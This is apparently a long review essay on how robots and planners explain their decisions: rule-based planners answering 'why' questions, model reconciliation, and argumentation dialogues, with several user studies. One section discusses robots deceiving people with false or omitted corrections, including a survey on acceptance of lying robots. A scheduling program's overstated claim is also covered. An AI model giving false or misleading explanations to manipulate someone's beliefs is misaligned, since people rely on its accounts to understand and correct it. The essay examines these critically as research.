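In ShopWorld, the ban on stealing has the higher priority, and both weights are 1. The robot's main options compare as follows.

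| Course of action | Objects stolen | Objects not brought home |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buy the watch and steal the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| Steal both | 2 | 0 |

The first two tie for best, and in the example the robot buys the glasses. To find a plan, the planner turns each rule into a small automaton that tracks whether the robot has satisfied or broken the rule so far. It combines these automata with its model of the shop, so that each state includes the history needed to check the rules. It then uses value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates the value of each state until the best action in each is clear.

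### How the robot answers "why"

Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, set out the procedure in detail. The program translates a question into the form "Why ψ?", where ψ is a formula about what the robot did. "Why didn't you buy anything?" becomes a question about why, for every object, it was always true that the robot had not bought it. The program then works through three cases:

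1. It checks whether ψ is true of what the robot did. If not, the question has a false premise, and the robot corrects it.
2. If ψ is true, it checks whether the robot could have made ψ false. It does so by running the planner with "not ψ" as the only rule. If no plan succeeds, the robot says that the alternative was impossible.
3. If an alternative exists, the program adds "not ψ" to the robot's real rules, at a higher priority than any of them, and plans again. The result is the best thing the robot could have done while making ψ false. The program compares its violations with those of the robot's actual behaviour.

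In the third case, the robot does not need to discuss every alternative, because if the best one would have been no improvement, none of the others would have been either.

The examples in the table come from Arnold and colleagues and from *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (2019), by Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues.

| Question | What the program does | Substance of the answer |
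|---|---|---|
| Why didn't you buy anything? | Finds a purchase in its record | It did buy the glasses. |
| Why didn't you buy everything? | Looks for a plan that buys both and finds none | That was impossible. |
| Why did you buy the glasses? | Plans again without buying them and finds an equally good plan | It could have avoided buying them without breaking a more important rule. |
| Why did you not leave the store while holding everything? | Plans again with that as the top rule and finds a worse plan | It could have, but only by breaking a more important rule. |
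| How would you have done that? | Reads the actions in the new plan | It would have picked up both, bought the watch and left. |
| What rules would you have broken? | Lists the new plan's violations | It would have left with glasses it hadn't bought. |
| How would that have been worse? | Compares the violations in the two plans | Stealing the glasses is worse than leaving without the watch. |

The robot can answer the last three questions without new planning, because the program keeps the alternative in memory until someone asks another "why" question. The program also stores the smallest set of facts that proves each violation. For the stolen glasses, those facts are that the robot has left the store, is holding the glasses and hasn't bought them. The robot doesn't yet use these facts in its answers.

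The answer about the glasses perhaps best shows the method's value. The robot had no reason to prefer them to the watch, and its answer reflects that, whereas a program that only had to sound convincing might easily have invented a preference.

The program derives its answer from the same rules, model of the shop and planning method that produced the action, so changing the rules would change both the robot's actions and its explanations. This matters because the robot computes the alternative only after someone asks, which may seem to be what Arnold and colleagues forbid. They do say that the third case "well approximates" the robot's reasoning, which is a little weaker than the exact report they demand elsewhere.

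### "Suppose you didn't have to"

People can also ask what the robot would have done under different rules. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues describe a person who tells the robot to suppose that it didn't have to leave the store while holding everything. The program removes that rule from a hypothetical set and plans again. With only the ban on stealing left, the robot replies that it would simply have left the store and broken no rules. If the person then says "make it so", the program removes the rule for real. This does not change the record of the trip, in which the robot bought the glasses.

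A person can also tell the robot after its trip that it must not leave the store. If the person then asks which rules it broke, the robot includes the new one. It is judging a past action by a rule it didn't have at the time. Anyone who wants to know why it left would need to know which rules it was following then.

The system gives new rules priority over old ones, and lets people remove a rule by stating it exactly. This is convenient for an owner, but a thief could also exploit it. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest letting only trusted users remove rules, and perhaps making some moral norms permanent.

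### What people made of the answers

To study the system's language, Kasenberg and colleagues recruited 90 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and used data from 89 of them. Each read five short dialogues between a person and the robot. One version used the system's normal answers. Another used generic replies written by the researchers, such as "The alternative was impossible", without naming the alternative. A third had the same content as the normal answers but left the rules in clumsy language close to the original formulas.

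Participants rated how much they agreed that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, understood how it made decisions, and trusted its ability to obey norms in a principled way. The normal answers scored significantly higher than both other versions on the first two measures. On trust, they scored significantly higher than the clumsy version (p = 0.004), but their advantage over the generic replies fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060). The paper nevertheless concludes that the results confirmed its hypothesis that the normal answers would earn more trust than both other versions.

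The study provides little evidence on whether faithful accounts are better for people. In their 2020 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues warn that all three versions used the same explanation algorithm and differed mainly in wording, so the results don't support the algorithm itself. Testing the Tufts view would require a comparison with a fluent but false explanation, which no participant read. The ratings also measured whether people felt they understood the robot, and a good false story might produce that feeling too. The researchers could have tested understanding by asking participants to predict what the robot would do with more money and marking their answers.

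### What the method needs to know

Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that the method's main limits are its assumptions that each action has one certain outcome, that the robot knows exactly how its world works, and that it can observe the true state of that world. Few streets or kitchens meet these conditions. When outcomes are uncertain, there is no single alternative to compare with, and a sensible plan may end badly through bad luck. It isn't obvious how a robot should explain that accurately and clearly.

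The robot understands only certain phrasings, and people who don't know them will struggle. It has no model of what the listener already knows or why they are asking, so it answers only the exact question, and it never speaks first. In the second case, it can say that an alternative was impossible but not why. An owner who asks why it didn't buy everything isn't told that there was too little money, although that is surely what the owner wanted to know.

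A faithful account can also be wrong about the world. If the robot on Forbes Avenue had used a map that wrongly placed its waiting spot behind the ramp, it might have faithfully reported that it was waiting behind the ramp. The report would have been false, but it would have pointed an engineer to the error in the map.

Speed is also a problem, particularly for researchers who insist on timely explanations. The algorithms' running time grows exponentially with the number of rules, among other things. On a poster for their 2020 conference paper, Kasenberg and colleagues call the planner "impractical for nontrivial domains".

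Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, later applied the same idea of planning again to a program that schedules hospital nurses. If a user asks why a nurse called Howard didn't have the day shift on 8 February 2024, the program forces Howard into that shift, makes a new schedule and reports the rules it breaks. In this case the search would not finish, so the program stopped it after five seconds and used the latest schedule it had found. It then told the user that "all possible schedules" with Howard on that shift would break some policy, and that other schedules might break different ones. An unfinished search can't establish that every schedule would break a rule. It would have been more faithful to say that the program had found no better schedule in five seconds. Of the 12 people who saw the explanation in a survey, five wanted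 more information.

Faster methods exist for simpler controllers. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes a program that explains the decisions of robots that run on behaviour trees, which are diagrams of checks and actions that a robot repeatedly works through in a set order. The program turns the tree into a model of what causes what, then changes one thing at a time to see what would have led to a different decision. For example, a robot that runs memory exercises might say that it stopped because the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or below it would have repeated the sequence.

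To test the method, they generated random trees, changed one fact about the starting situation in each run and checked whether the robot behaved differently. It did in 687 of 1,800 comparisons, and the changed fact was among the explanations every time. The program always answered in under half a second, but it sometimes produced as many as 14 explanations, which is too many for someone in a hurry. The accuracy of the explanations also depends on designers giving the program a correct model of how the robot's surroundings work.

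### Robots that have no rules to report

Both methods need a controller with parts that a program can read. A VLA model has no list of rules and no planner to rerun under different rules. If it writes a reasoning trace, the trace may not reflect how it decided. Love and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that a language model's explanation matches the robot's reasoning. The Tufts standard therefore seems to exclude most robots that learn their behaviour. A critic could fairly object that a standard only simple robots can meet isn't much use.

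Arnold and colleagues reply that the standard should not change to suit the technology. They compare researchers who redefine explanation to fit opaque systems to the drunk who looks for his keys under a lamp-post because the light is better there. They say some robots may not be suitable for very social settings, at least without a person present who can speak with more authority about what the robot can and can't do. They don't hold every machine to this standard. A chess program can win without explaining its moves, and a Mars rover may not need to explain itself to engineers who already understand it in detail.

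This position is consistent, but the robots it would keep out of homes and hospitals may be much more capable than those it would let in. Arnold and colleagues also have not shown that their own method works outside a simulated shop with two items for sale. Their case is stronger where people have to contest what a robot did than where they mostly need it to do the job well.

A middle way may be to put explicit rules around a learned system. Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) do this in *Normative Narrator* for a simulated taxi that learned to drive by trial and error. Before each move, a separate module counts the norms each possible action would violate and lets the taxi choose only from the actions that violate the fewest. In one example, a passenger asks to go east to a hotel during a hurricane, but the taxi goes west. The module can explain that a hurricane counts as an emergency, that the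 taxi must head for safety in an emergency, and that the shelter is to the west.

Over 100 trial runs, the taxi delivered its passenger 55 per cent of the time with the module and 98 per cent without it, partly because the taxi with the module spent so long waiting in safe places. But with the module it never broke the rule to head for safety, which it broke about seven times per run on average without it. The explanations faithfully report why the module ruled out some actions, but if several remain, the learned system makes the final choice. A passenger could find out why the taxi wouldn't go east, but not necessarily why it took one permitted route to the shelter rather than another.

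## The view that an explanation should correct the listener's picture of the task

The robot in ShopWorld can tell its owner that it couldn't buy both the glasses and the watch, but it can't tell her that it had too little money. A group of planning researchers at Arizona State University considers that missing fact to be the explanation. The owner asks because she thinks the robot had more money than it did. Once she knows how much it really had, she can see that it did as well as it could.

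In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot's plan puzzles people when their picture of the task differs from the robot's. Earlier planning programs explained their plans from their own picture alone. The group calls this a soliloquy and thinks it helps only experts who know the program well. They propose *model reconciliation* instead, in which the robot looks for the smallest set of corrections to the person's picture that would make its plan look best to that person too.

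### The definition

A *model* here is a complete description of a planning task. It lists the facts that hold at the start, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The robot plans with its own model, M^R. The person judges the plan by M^H, which is what they take the robot's model to be. The robot's plan π* is optimal in M^R, meaning that no other plan reaches the goal at a lower cost. An explanation is a set of corrections ℰ to the person's model, and it is *complete* if the plan is optimal there too once the person has accepted them:

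$$C(\pi^{*},M^{R})=C^{*}_{M^{R}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad C(\pi^{*},M^{H}+\mathcal{E})=C^{*}_{M^{H}+\mathcal{E}}$$

C(π*, M) is the cost of the plan in model M, and is infinite if the plan wouldn't work there. C*_M is the cost of the best plan in that model. Showing that the robot's plan would work isn't enough, because the person might still think of a better one.

Every correction must also agree with the robot's model, although the formulas do not include this condition. The robot may therefore add only facts that its own model contains and remove only facts that its model lacks.

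### A worked example

Suppose a nurse is waiting for a delivery robot to cross a hospital. She believes the ramp route takes 5 minutes, the lift 7 and the long way 8. The robot takes the long way. She doesn't know that the ramp is closed, that the lift is out of service, or that there is a new code for a door that none of these routes goes through. The table shows her picture of the task after each possible set of corrections.

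| What the robot tells her | Ramp | Lift | Long way | Best route in her picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 7 | 8 | Ramp |
| Door code | 5 | 7 | 8 | Ramp |
| Lift out of service | 5 | none | 8 | Ramp |
| Lift out of service, door code | 5 | none | 8 | Ramp |
| Ramp closed | none | 7 | 8 | Lift |
| Ramp closed, door code | none | 7 | 8 | Lift |
| Ramp closed, lift out of service | none | none | 8 | Long way |
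| All three | none | none | 8 | Long way |

If the robot mentions only the ramp, she will wonder why it didn't take the lift, which still looks a minute faster. Telling her about the ramp and the lift is enough. The door code makes no difference to any route, so the robot leaves it out.

Simpler methods do worse. A robot that listed every difference between the models would include the door code and, in a real hospital, perhaps hundreds of other changes. A robot that listed only differences about the actions in its plan would have none to list, because nothing about the long way has changed.

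If the nurse asks only why the robot didn't take the ramp, it is enough for the robot to say that the ramp was closed, though she may then ask about the lift.

### Explanations that later corrections cannot undo

A complete explanation can fail once the person learns another true fact. The 2017 paper gives the example of the Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this sees the robot pick up a block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down, and thinks tucking the arm was unnecessary. The smallest complete explanation is that the robot can't drive unless its arm is tucked.

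Later the person finds out that the torso must be down as well. Since they still don't know that tucking the arm lowers it, they think the robot should have tucked its arm and then crouched, and that the original plan could never have worked. The robot could have prevented this by saying that it must lower its torso to drive and that tucking its arm does so. Once the person knows those two facts, the plan will still look optimal to them whatever else they learn about the robot's model.

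An explanation with this property is *monotonic*. If Δ is the full set of differences between the two models, the condition is

$$C(\pi^{*},M^{H}+\mathcal{E}')=C^{*}_{M^{H}+\mathcal{E}'}\quad\text{for every }\mathcal{E}'\text{ with }\mathcal{E}\subseteq\mathcal{E}'\subseteq\Delta$$

The smallest monotonic explanation is at least as long as the smallest complete one. In the hospital example, the two are the same, because the news about the door code changes nothing. Monotonic explanations are most useful when a person and a robot work together for a long time, because an explanation of today's plan could otherwise make yesterday's plan look foolish.

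### How the search works

To find the smallest complete explanation, the program searches through possible models rather than possible plans:

1. It starts with the person's model and checks whether the robot's plan is optimal there.
2. If not, it makes new models, each with one more correction taken from the robot's model.
3. It checks these in order of how many corrections they contain, and stops at the first in which the plan is optimal.

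The program tries small sets of corrections before large ones, so no explanation is shorter than the one it finds. It saves time by trying only corrections that affect the robot's plan or the plan the person would currently expect. The nurse expects the robot to use the ramp, so the program corrects her belief about the ramp. She would then expect it to use the lift, so the program corrects that belief too, and it never has to consider the door.

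The search for a monotonic explanation works in the opposite direction, starting with the robot's model and restoring the person's mistakes to find the largest set that the robot can safely leave uncorrected. The explanation corrects the rest. If restoring one mistake makes the plan look bad, the program can skip every larger set that includes it.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches on standard planning problems. They created the human models by randomly deleting parts of the robot's model. With ten differences between the models, the smallest complete explanations contained two or three corrections in a block-stacking domain and one or two in a domain about planetary rovers. In a logistics domain with five differences, they contained four or five. The program must solve a planning problem to check each possible model, and the number of possible models doubles with each added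 difference. One block-stacking problem took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

The group also tried a quicker test, which accepts a set of corrections if the robot's plan now works, every action in it contributes something, and either the plan now takes less effort or the plan the person expected no longer works. In the hospital, this test would accept "the ramp is closed" as enough, and the nurse would still wonder about the lift.

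### When the robot doesn't know what the person believes

This requires the robot to know the person's model, and the 2017 paper assumes that it does. The group's later book, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), relaxes the assumption. Its example is a search-and-rescue robot that is unsure about four points in its commander's picture of a damaged building, which leaves 16 possible models. The robot can look for one set of corrections that works for all 16.

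The robot needs to test only two of the possible models, the one that makes the task as easy as the uncertain points allow and the one that makes it as hard. If the robot's plan works in the hardest model, it works in all of them, and if no plan beats it in the easiest, none can beat it in the others. But an explanation designed for every possible listener will tell the actual listener things she already knows, which may annoy her and reduce her trust, according to the book. The robot can avoid this by asking questions first. If the commander says she already knows that a certain path has collapsed, the plan may need no explanation.

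Dung and Son (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, start with a robot that knows nothing about the person's model and learns what it needs from their objections. The robot proposes its plan, at first without any explanation, and the person gives one of four replies:

- The plan is now one of the best in their model, so they accept it.
- They already knew something that the robot has just told them.
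- The plan wouldn't work in their model, and they say which step fails and why.
- They have a cheaper plan, and they say what it is.

After an objection, the robot works out which corrections might resolve it, adds them to its list of possible proposals, and tries the shortest proposal first. When the person suggests a plan that seems more efficient, the robot checks it against its own model to find out why it would fail. In the hospital, the nurse would respond to the robot's first proposal by suggesting the ramp route, and the robot would check and tell her that the ramp is closed. She would then suggest the lift, hear that it is out of service, and accept the long way. From her two rejections, the robot would learn the only two mistakes that mattered, without ever finding out what she believed about the door.

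Dung and Son tested the algorithm on 12 planning problems, altering the human model in six ways. The dialogues lasted one to seven rounds. One took more than an hour, nearly all of it spent on planning. But the "human" was a program that could always produce its best plan and identify the exact condition that made a step fail, which few people could do. The program also accepted every correction it did not already have. It could reject the robot's plan but could not dispute the robot's facts.

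Real listeners may only partly believe what a robot tells them. In *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024), the robot keeps a probability for each model the person might hold, and asks how much the person trusts each of its arguments. In the paper's example, a person gives an argument a trust score of 0.6 out of 1. After adjusting for the way people misjudge probabilities, the robot gives a total probability of about 0.62 to the models that agree with the argument. With this method, the nurse could tell the robot that she rather doubted the lift was broken, and the robot would infer that its explanation hadn't yet succeeded.

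A more recent approach is to guess where the user's picture differs from the robot's. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) points out that people who rely on an assistive robot would find it cumbersome to spell out everything they believe about it. Its system gives the user's question and the robot's records to a language model, which predicts the differences. This removes the need for a formal model of the user's beliefs, but the corrections are no longer guaranteed to be sufficient.

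### The group's studies with people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method in two studies, published under the same main title as the 2017 paper. Both studies used maps of a building after a disaster, with rubble blocking some paths.

In one study, 22 students played the robot. Each saw 12 plans, along with the true map and a teammate's outdated one, and marked on the teammate's map whatever would show that the plan was correct and optimal. The 12 students who received only that instruction mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were the smallest complete ones. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* cites this as a sign that people naturally produce such explanations, but it is better evidence that they can do so when asked. Students who weren't asked to be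 brief mostly included everything, though the maps were small and they had no time limit.

Some students' explanations left out rubble that their teammate would no longer believe was there after watching the robot drive through. This matters for robots that explain their actions afterwards, because watching the robot may already have corrected part of people's picture of the task.

In the other study, 27 people played the robot's commander. They saw an outdated map and a plan, and had to either decide whether the plan was optimal or merely workable, or pass. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice", and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

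The study also measured how much plan cost rises when a robot avoids explaining itself by doing what people expect. The robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Plans that were optimal on the person's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

People asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was optimal on their own map. The group's definition leaves nothing to explain in these cases, because it assumes people are perfect planners who will recognise the best plan once they have the facts. These participants evidently weren't sure they had recognised it. The book suggests that a robot could help by simplifying the problem or by showing that a specific alternative would be worse.

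*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still cites map studies of this kind as evidence that model reconciliation is a natural and effective way to explain plans. These studies show that people can use corrections to a map. But the researchers drew both maps, so they knew exactly what each person had wrong, and all the corrections were true. They also did not compare the results with those of people who judged the same plans without help.

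### When the robot is the one that is wrong

The method treats the robot's model as correct, so a complete explanation will pass on any mistake the robot has made to the listener. Suppose Starship was right that a mapping error put its robot on the kerb ramp on Forbes Avenue. The smallest correction to Emily Ackerman's picture of the task might then have been that the robot's waiting place was on the ramp. With that correction, stopping there would have been optimal, and the robot's explanation would have been complete by the method's definition.

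*Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) replies that a robot would already have changed its model if it knew the model was wrong, and that an explanation may lead someone to report the error. This is a fair point, since the correction names the faulty fact, so anyone who knows better can see what to dispute. The 2017 paper likewise lets a person negotiate over the robot's model instead of accepting a correction.

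The group built this into RADAR, a program that helps commanders plan emergency responses. In one example, a commander planning how to fight a fire in Tempe asks why the plan includes notifying a fire chief at several points. RADAR explains that the chief must be alerted before anyone deploys rescuers or big engines. The commander accepts this for the rescuers but rejects it for the engines. RADAR then changes its own model and makes a new plan.

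A veto works well for an expert who knows the rules better than the program. It works less well for the nurse, who can't see the ramp from her ward, or for a passer-by, who has no authority to edit a delivery company's map. The veto also goes beyond the original definition, which doesn't allow for correcting the robot. Researchers who study argument instead assume that either side may be wrong.

A complete explanation shows that the plan was best given the robot's goals and costs, but not that it was good by the listener's standards. Ackerman might have understood exactly why the robot stopped and still have objected that its costs gave no weight to people who needed the ramp.

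### False corrections that work just as well

The formula for a complete explanation doesn't require the corrections to be true. The robot could falsely tell the nurse that a flood has cut off both the ramp and the lift. This would take one correction instead of two, and the long way would look just as good to her. Only the separate condition that corrections must agree with the robot's model rules out this lie. The 2017 paper says that a planner without this condition could deceive people with explanations it knows to be false.

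The group later studied the problem openly. "Once I have a mental model of you, I can manipulate it," Subbarao Kambhampati, one of its leaders, said in ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019). In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine a search of a building after an earthquake. One searcher takes a roundabout route, and a teammate can't understand why. The true explanation would have to list several piles of rubble, but a single false statement, that a certain door is blocked, would also explain the route. In one version a person told this lie to another person, in the second a robot told it to a person, and in the third a person told it to a robot.

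Participants leaned towards accepting the lie, and approval was highest, at about 60 per cent, when the robot was the one deceived. When they heard that the teammate would probably find out, approval disappeared in every version except that one. Across all the scenarios in the study, which included other kinds of manipulation, opinion split into two camps with little in between. The group's book concludes that lay users seem open to deceptive robots if the team is guaranteed to benefit. That reading is generous, because people were most comfortable with lying to a robot, which is weak evidence of whether they would let one lie to them.

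The survey also asked about the statement that two parts of the building didn't connect, which was true but had played no part in the planning. Arnold and colleagues would reject such an account as a story fitted to the behaviour afterwards, but only 15 per cent of participants objected when one person said this to another. Support was about ten percentage points higher when a robot said it to a person.

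The group does not conclude that robots should lie. In its book, it notes that lying takes more computation, because a truthful robot chooses only among the real differences between the two models (three in the hospital example), while a lying one could change anything. The group also warns that the robot may be wrong about what is good for the team, and that people may judge it more harshly for a lie that goes wrong than for an honest mistake. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare such lies to a doctor's placebos, which depend on patients' trust and stop working once patients learn that doctors use them.

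A robot that says only true things can still leave people misinformed. If the nurse wrongly believed that only staff could use the lift, the smallest complete explanation would be that the ramp is closed, and the robot would have no reason to correct her about the lift. The book acknowledges that this may amount to lying by omission. A monotonic explanation would at least add that the lift is out of service, because otherwise the plan would look wrong as soon as she learned that robots could use the lift.

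Also, only somebody with access to the robot's model can check whether the robot follows the rule that corrections must agree with that model. The nurse will find the long way equally reasonable whether she hears about a broken lift or an invented flood. Her satisfaction therefore can't show which robot she is dealing with, and she would have to go and look at the ramp to find out.

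## The view that an account must stand up to challenge

*Computational argumentation* is the study of how programs can weigh conflicting claims and the reasons for them. It treats the robot's claims as open to dispute, unlike model reconciliation in its original form. Researchers who have applied it to machines that explain themselves include Elizabeth Sklar, Simon Parsons, Elizabeth Black, Nir Oren and Francesca Toni.

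Black and Sklar, in *Computational argumentation to support multi-party human-robot interaction*, write that people and machines must be able to challenge each other's justifications and influence each other's decisions. On this view, an account is good enough for discussion only if a person can challenge any part of it, get an answer, and win the argument when she is right. A robot that gave a true reason but only repeated it when challenged would fail this test.

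Sklar, Azhar and colleagues, in *A Case for Argumentation to Enable Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe what goes wrong when a robot can only take orders and report back, and can't talk things through as two people doing the same job would. If it fails at a task, it can say so but can't discuss why or what to try next. It can't object to an order it has reason to think will fail, or interrupt its task to suggest something better that the person hasn't thought of.

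### Types of dialogue

The philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classified dialogues by what each party knows at the start and what each wants from the conversation. Sklar and colleagues wrote rules for five of these dialogue types. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type | When it fits | At the kerb ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | One party thinks the other knows the answer | What are you waiting for? |
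| Inquiry | Neither party knows, and they work it out together | Is there enough room for you behind the ramp? |
| Persuasion | One party wants to change what the other believes | You don't have to wait there. |
| Negotiation | They bargain over a scarce resource, or over who does what | If you reverse, I'll press the crossing button for you. |
| Deliberation | They decide together what to do | Where should you wait next time? |

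The robot chooses a type of dialogue by comparing its own beliefs with what it thinks the person believes. Black and Sklar explain that it can start a persuasion dialogue if it thinks they disagree, an information-seeking dialogue if it thinks one of them knows something the other doesn't, and an inquiry if it thinks neither knows. Sklar and Azhar, in *Argumentation-Based Dialogue Games for Shared Control in Human-Robot Systems*, use such dialogues so that the person and the robot can take turns leading without a script.

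Each type of dialogue has its own permitted moves. In a persuasion dialogue, one party asserts a claim, and the other accepts it, asserts the opposite or challenges it. After a challenge, the speaker must give reasons, which the other party can challenge in turn. Neither party may repeat a move, so the dialogue always ends, either in agreement or in an impasse.

Sklar and colleagues suggest that a robot should assert or accept a claim only if it has an argument for it that survives the counterarguments the robot knows about. A robot that followed this rule wouldn't make a claim just to calm someone down, or accept one just because the person was angry.

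### Argument schemes and critical questions

In this work, an *argument* is a conclusion and the premises that support it. The premises must be consistent with one another and imply the conclusion, and each must be necessary. Someone can *rebut* an argument by arguing for the opposite conclusion, or *undermine* it by arguing against one of its premises.

An *argument scheme* is a standard pattern of reasoning, listed with critical questions that people can ask about it. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. The premises are a fact about the patient, a goal, and the claim that a treatment promotes that goal. The conclusion is that doctors should consider the treatment. People can then ask whether the treatment has already failed for this patient, whether it has caused side effects, whether the patient's condition rules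 it out, and whether something else would achieve the same goal.

Schemes help people see where an argument is likely to be weak. A robot might argue that it should stop on the ramp because it can wait for the light there. The last of the medical questions applies here, since the robot could wait somewhere else.

### A dispute about the ramp

To determine who has won once both sides have given their arguments, most researchers in the field use the theory of *abstract argumentation*, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. The theory represents only which arguments attack which others, not what they are about.

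Suppose someone blocked by the robot on Forbes Avenue could have argued with it. The robot gives arguments A and C, and the person gives B and D.

| Argument | Claim and reason | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stopping there was right, because the light was red. | |
| B | Stopping there was wrong, because it blocks the ramp and the robot could wait further back. | A |
| C | The robot can't wait further back, because its map has no other waiting place. | B |
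| D | It can, because its camera shows free pavement. | C |

A program can work out the result in four steps:

1. Nothing attacks D, so it accepts D.
2. D attacks C, so it rejects C.
3. Only C attacked B, so it accepts B.
4. B attacks A, so it rejects A.

In general, a set of arguments *E* defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. Let *F*(*E*) be all the arguments that *E* defends. The program starts with the empty set and applies *F* until nothing changes:

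$$F(\varnothing)=\{D\},\qquad F(\{D\})=\{B,D\},\qquad F(\{B,D\})=\{B,D\}$$

The final set, B and D, is the *grounded extension*. It is the most cautious of several sets that Dung's theory defines, because it includes only arguments that the program has to accept.

The robot should now concede that stopping on the ramp was wrong and that it could have waited elsewhere. It doesn't have to concede anything about the light, which nobody disputed. It should back off the ramp, add the free pavement to its map as a waiting place, and report the correction to the company so that other robots don't stop on the ramp. Its record should still show that it stopped there because of the map, since losing the argument doesn't change why it acted.

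The result is provisional. If the robot then found that the free pavement was wet concrete, it could use that fact to attack D. C would be accepted again, so B would be rejected and A would be accepted.

### Questioning a plan

In *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning*, Mahesar and Parsons (2021) apply argument schemes to a program that plans sequences of actions. The user can ask four kinds of question, and the planner answers each kind with a particular scheme.

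| The user asks | The planner must show | The user can then ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Could this plan be a solution? | Each action leads to the next state, and the last state meets all the goals | Any action, state or goal |
| Could you carry out this action? | The conditions for the action hold at that point | A state |
| Could this state come about? | An action in the plan produces it | An action |
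| Could the plan achieve this goal? | An action in the plan leads to a state where the goal holds | An action or a state |

The user begins with the question about the whole plan. She can then question any answer the planner has given, but can't ask the same question about the same part of the plan twice.

The dialogue can end in three ways. If the planner can't build an argument because a premise is false, the plan is invalid and the explanation unacceptable. If the user has asked every possible question and the planner has answered them all, the plan is valid and the explanation acceptable. If the user stops asking questions sooner, the system records the explanation as acceptable but doesn't declare the plan valid.

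In the paper's example, the planner has to rearrange three toy blocks. The user asks whether the plan could be a solution and whether the planner could lift block A off block B. The planner replies that A is on B and has nothing on top of it. The user asks nothing more, so the explanation counts as acceptable. It would also count as acceptable if the user stopped asking because she was tired or had to leave.

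Mahesar and Parsons show that the argument for a plan can be defended against every question if and only if the plan is valid. This guards against a planner that has made a mistake by its own standards. But all four questions test only whether something is possible, not whether something else would have been better. A plan to wait on the kerb ramp and then cross would pass, because it would work.

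They also assume a rational user who accepts as true only the facts in the planner's model. She can challenge any part of the account and get an answer, but she can't win by pointing to something missing from the model, such as free pavement that she can see.

### Finding where two histories diverge

A person may instead be wrong about what the robot believed or which plans it had. Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, designed a dialogue to find such differences. Each party has a *trace*, a step-by-step record of what the robot perceived, what it believed, which plan it chose and what it did. The robot's trace is its log, and the person's is what she thinks happened. Neither party sees the other's trace at the start, and they reveal only as much as the disagreement requires:

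1. One party asks why the robot did, or didn't do, something at a certain time.
2. The other names the plan that led to the action. If the question was why the robot didn't act, the other party can first ask why it should have.
3. The first party can ask why the robot would choose that plan. The other then lists the beliefs that triggered it and when the robot held them.
4. The first party accepts each belief or says that the robot didn't hold it at that time.
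5. They trace a disputed belief back to the sensor reading or earlier plan that produced or removed it.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot such as a Mars rover has to drive to a waypoint and then to a site where it will drill for a sample. It stops at the waypoint, and the human asks why it didn't make the second move at time 17. The robot asks why it should have. The human replies that the robot was at the waypoint, wanted to reach the drilling site and believed the terrain was safe. The robot agrees with the first two points but says that from time 15 it no longer believed the terrain was safe. When the human asks why, the robot says it perceived the change.

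The two parties can also agree on all the facts and still expect different behaviour. In another example, a robot inspects a site such as a nuclear waste store. One day, both the walls and the barrels are due for inspection, and the robot inspects the barrels. The human asks why it didn't inspect the walls, and each party names the plan it thought applied. The human thought the walls had priority, whereas the robot's program puts the barrels first.

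Dennis and Oren prove that the dialogue always ends, because each line of questioning either closes or moves to an earlier time, and no trace goes back before time 0. They also show that if the parties disagree about an action, some dialogue will uncover the cause of their disagreement, whether it is a sensor reading, a plan that one party didn't know about or a different order of priority.

The proofs assume that both parties apply the robot's rules without error. In the examples, a second program played the human. A person would have to remember what she thought the robot believed at each moment and work out what followed from it, which is a lot to expect of someone who isn't debugging the robot. Dennis and Oren leave forgetful participants for future work. A single run may also find only one of several disagreements.

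The dialogue suits disputes about what happened inside the robot, which the robot's log should usually settle. It can't show whether the terrain really was unsafe for the rover.

### A protocol based on real explanations

Researchers designed both of these dialogues from theory. Madumal, Miller and colleagues instead began with 398 explanations in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), taken from transcripts of journalists' interviews, Supreme Court hearings, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and conversations with chatbots. They labelled each part of each conversation, for example as a why-question or a counterargument, and built a protocol from the sequences they found.

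They found that people switch from explanation to argument and back. Someone asks a question and gets an explanation, which she can accept, question further or dispute. If she disputes it, the explainer can agree, give a counterargument or explain further. When the argument is over, the explanation can resume. Argument was common in conversations between people, except in the Reddit sessions, but rare in the 85 conversations with software. Perhaps people saw no point in arguing with the chatbots of the time.

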